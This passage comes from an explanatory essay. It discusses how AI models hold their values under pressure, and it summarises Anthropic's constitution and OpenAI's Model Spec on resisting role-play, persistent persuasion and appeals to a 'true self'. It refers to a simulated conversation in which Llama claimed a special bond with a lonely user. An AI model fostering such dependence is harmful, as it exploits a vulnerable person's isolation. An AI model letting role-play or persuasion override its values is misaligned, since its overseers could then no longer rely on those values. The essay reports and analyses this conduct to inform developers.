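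A bad reply matters for deployment if its cause can arise in use. An ordinary chatbot user can't change a model's activations, so the strange identities that Lu and colleagues produced by changing them are weak evidence about ordinary use. But a lonely person could easily have a conversation like Llama's. One simulated conversation can't show how often a model would fail such a person, but it gives a developer good reason to find out before release.

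### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave under pressure, but neither applies to Llama. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to adapt its tone to the setting while keeping its values constant, as an actor does. Claude should resist attempts to destabilise those values through role-play, persistent pressure or appeals to a different "true self". If somebody makes a persuasive case for crossing one of its few absolute limits, Claude can acknowledge that the argument is interesting and still refuse.

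OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules above anything a user writes. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI tells its models not to let lower-ranking text change how they interpret a higher-ranking rule, whether that text is a command, a moral appeal or a clever argument. This also applies to the model's own earlier replies, which would include a claim of a special bond like the one Llama made. In October 2025, OpenAI added that its models should support a user's ties to other people, even if the user sees the model as a companion.

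These demands resemble the 1955 code of conduct for American prisoners of war. Ordering a model to resist does not make it able to, and the same was true of prisoners. But a developer can keep training and testing a model until it resists more reliably, which no army could do with its soldiers.

Anthropic also explains its reasons in the constitution and hopes that Claude will endorse them on reflection. This gives Claude part of the opportunity that Bradley and Saad think Emma should have. But Anthropic acknowledges that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement, so it doesn't treat it as strong evidence that the document is right. Bradley and Saad see a similar problem with asking Emma to consent to her training, because the company would have to train her before she could agree to it.
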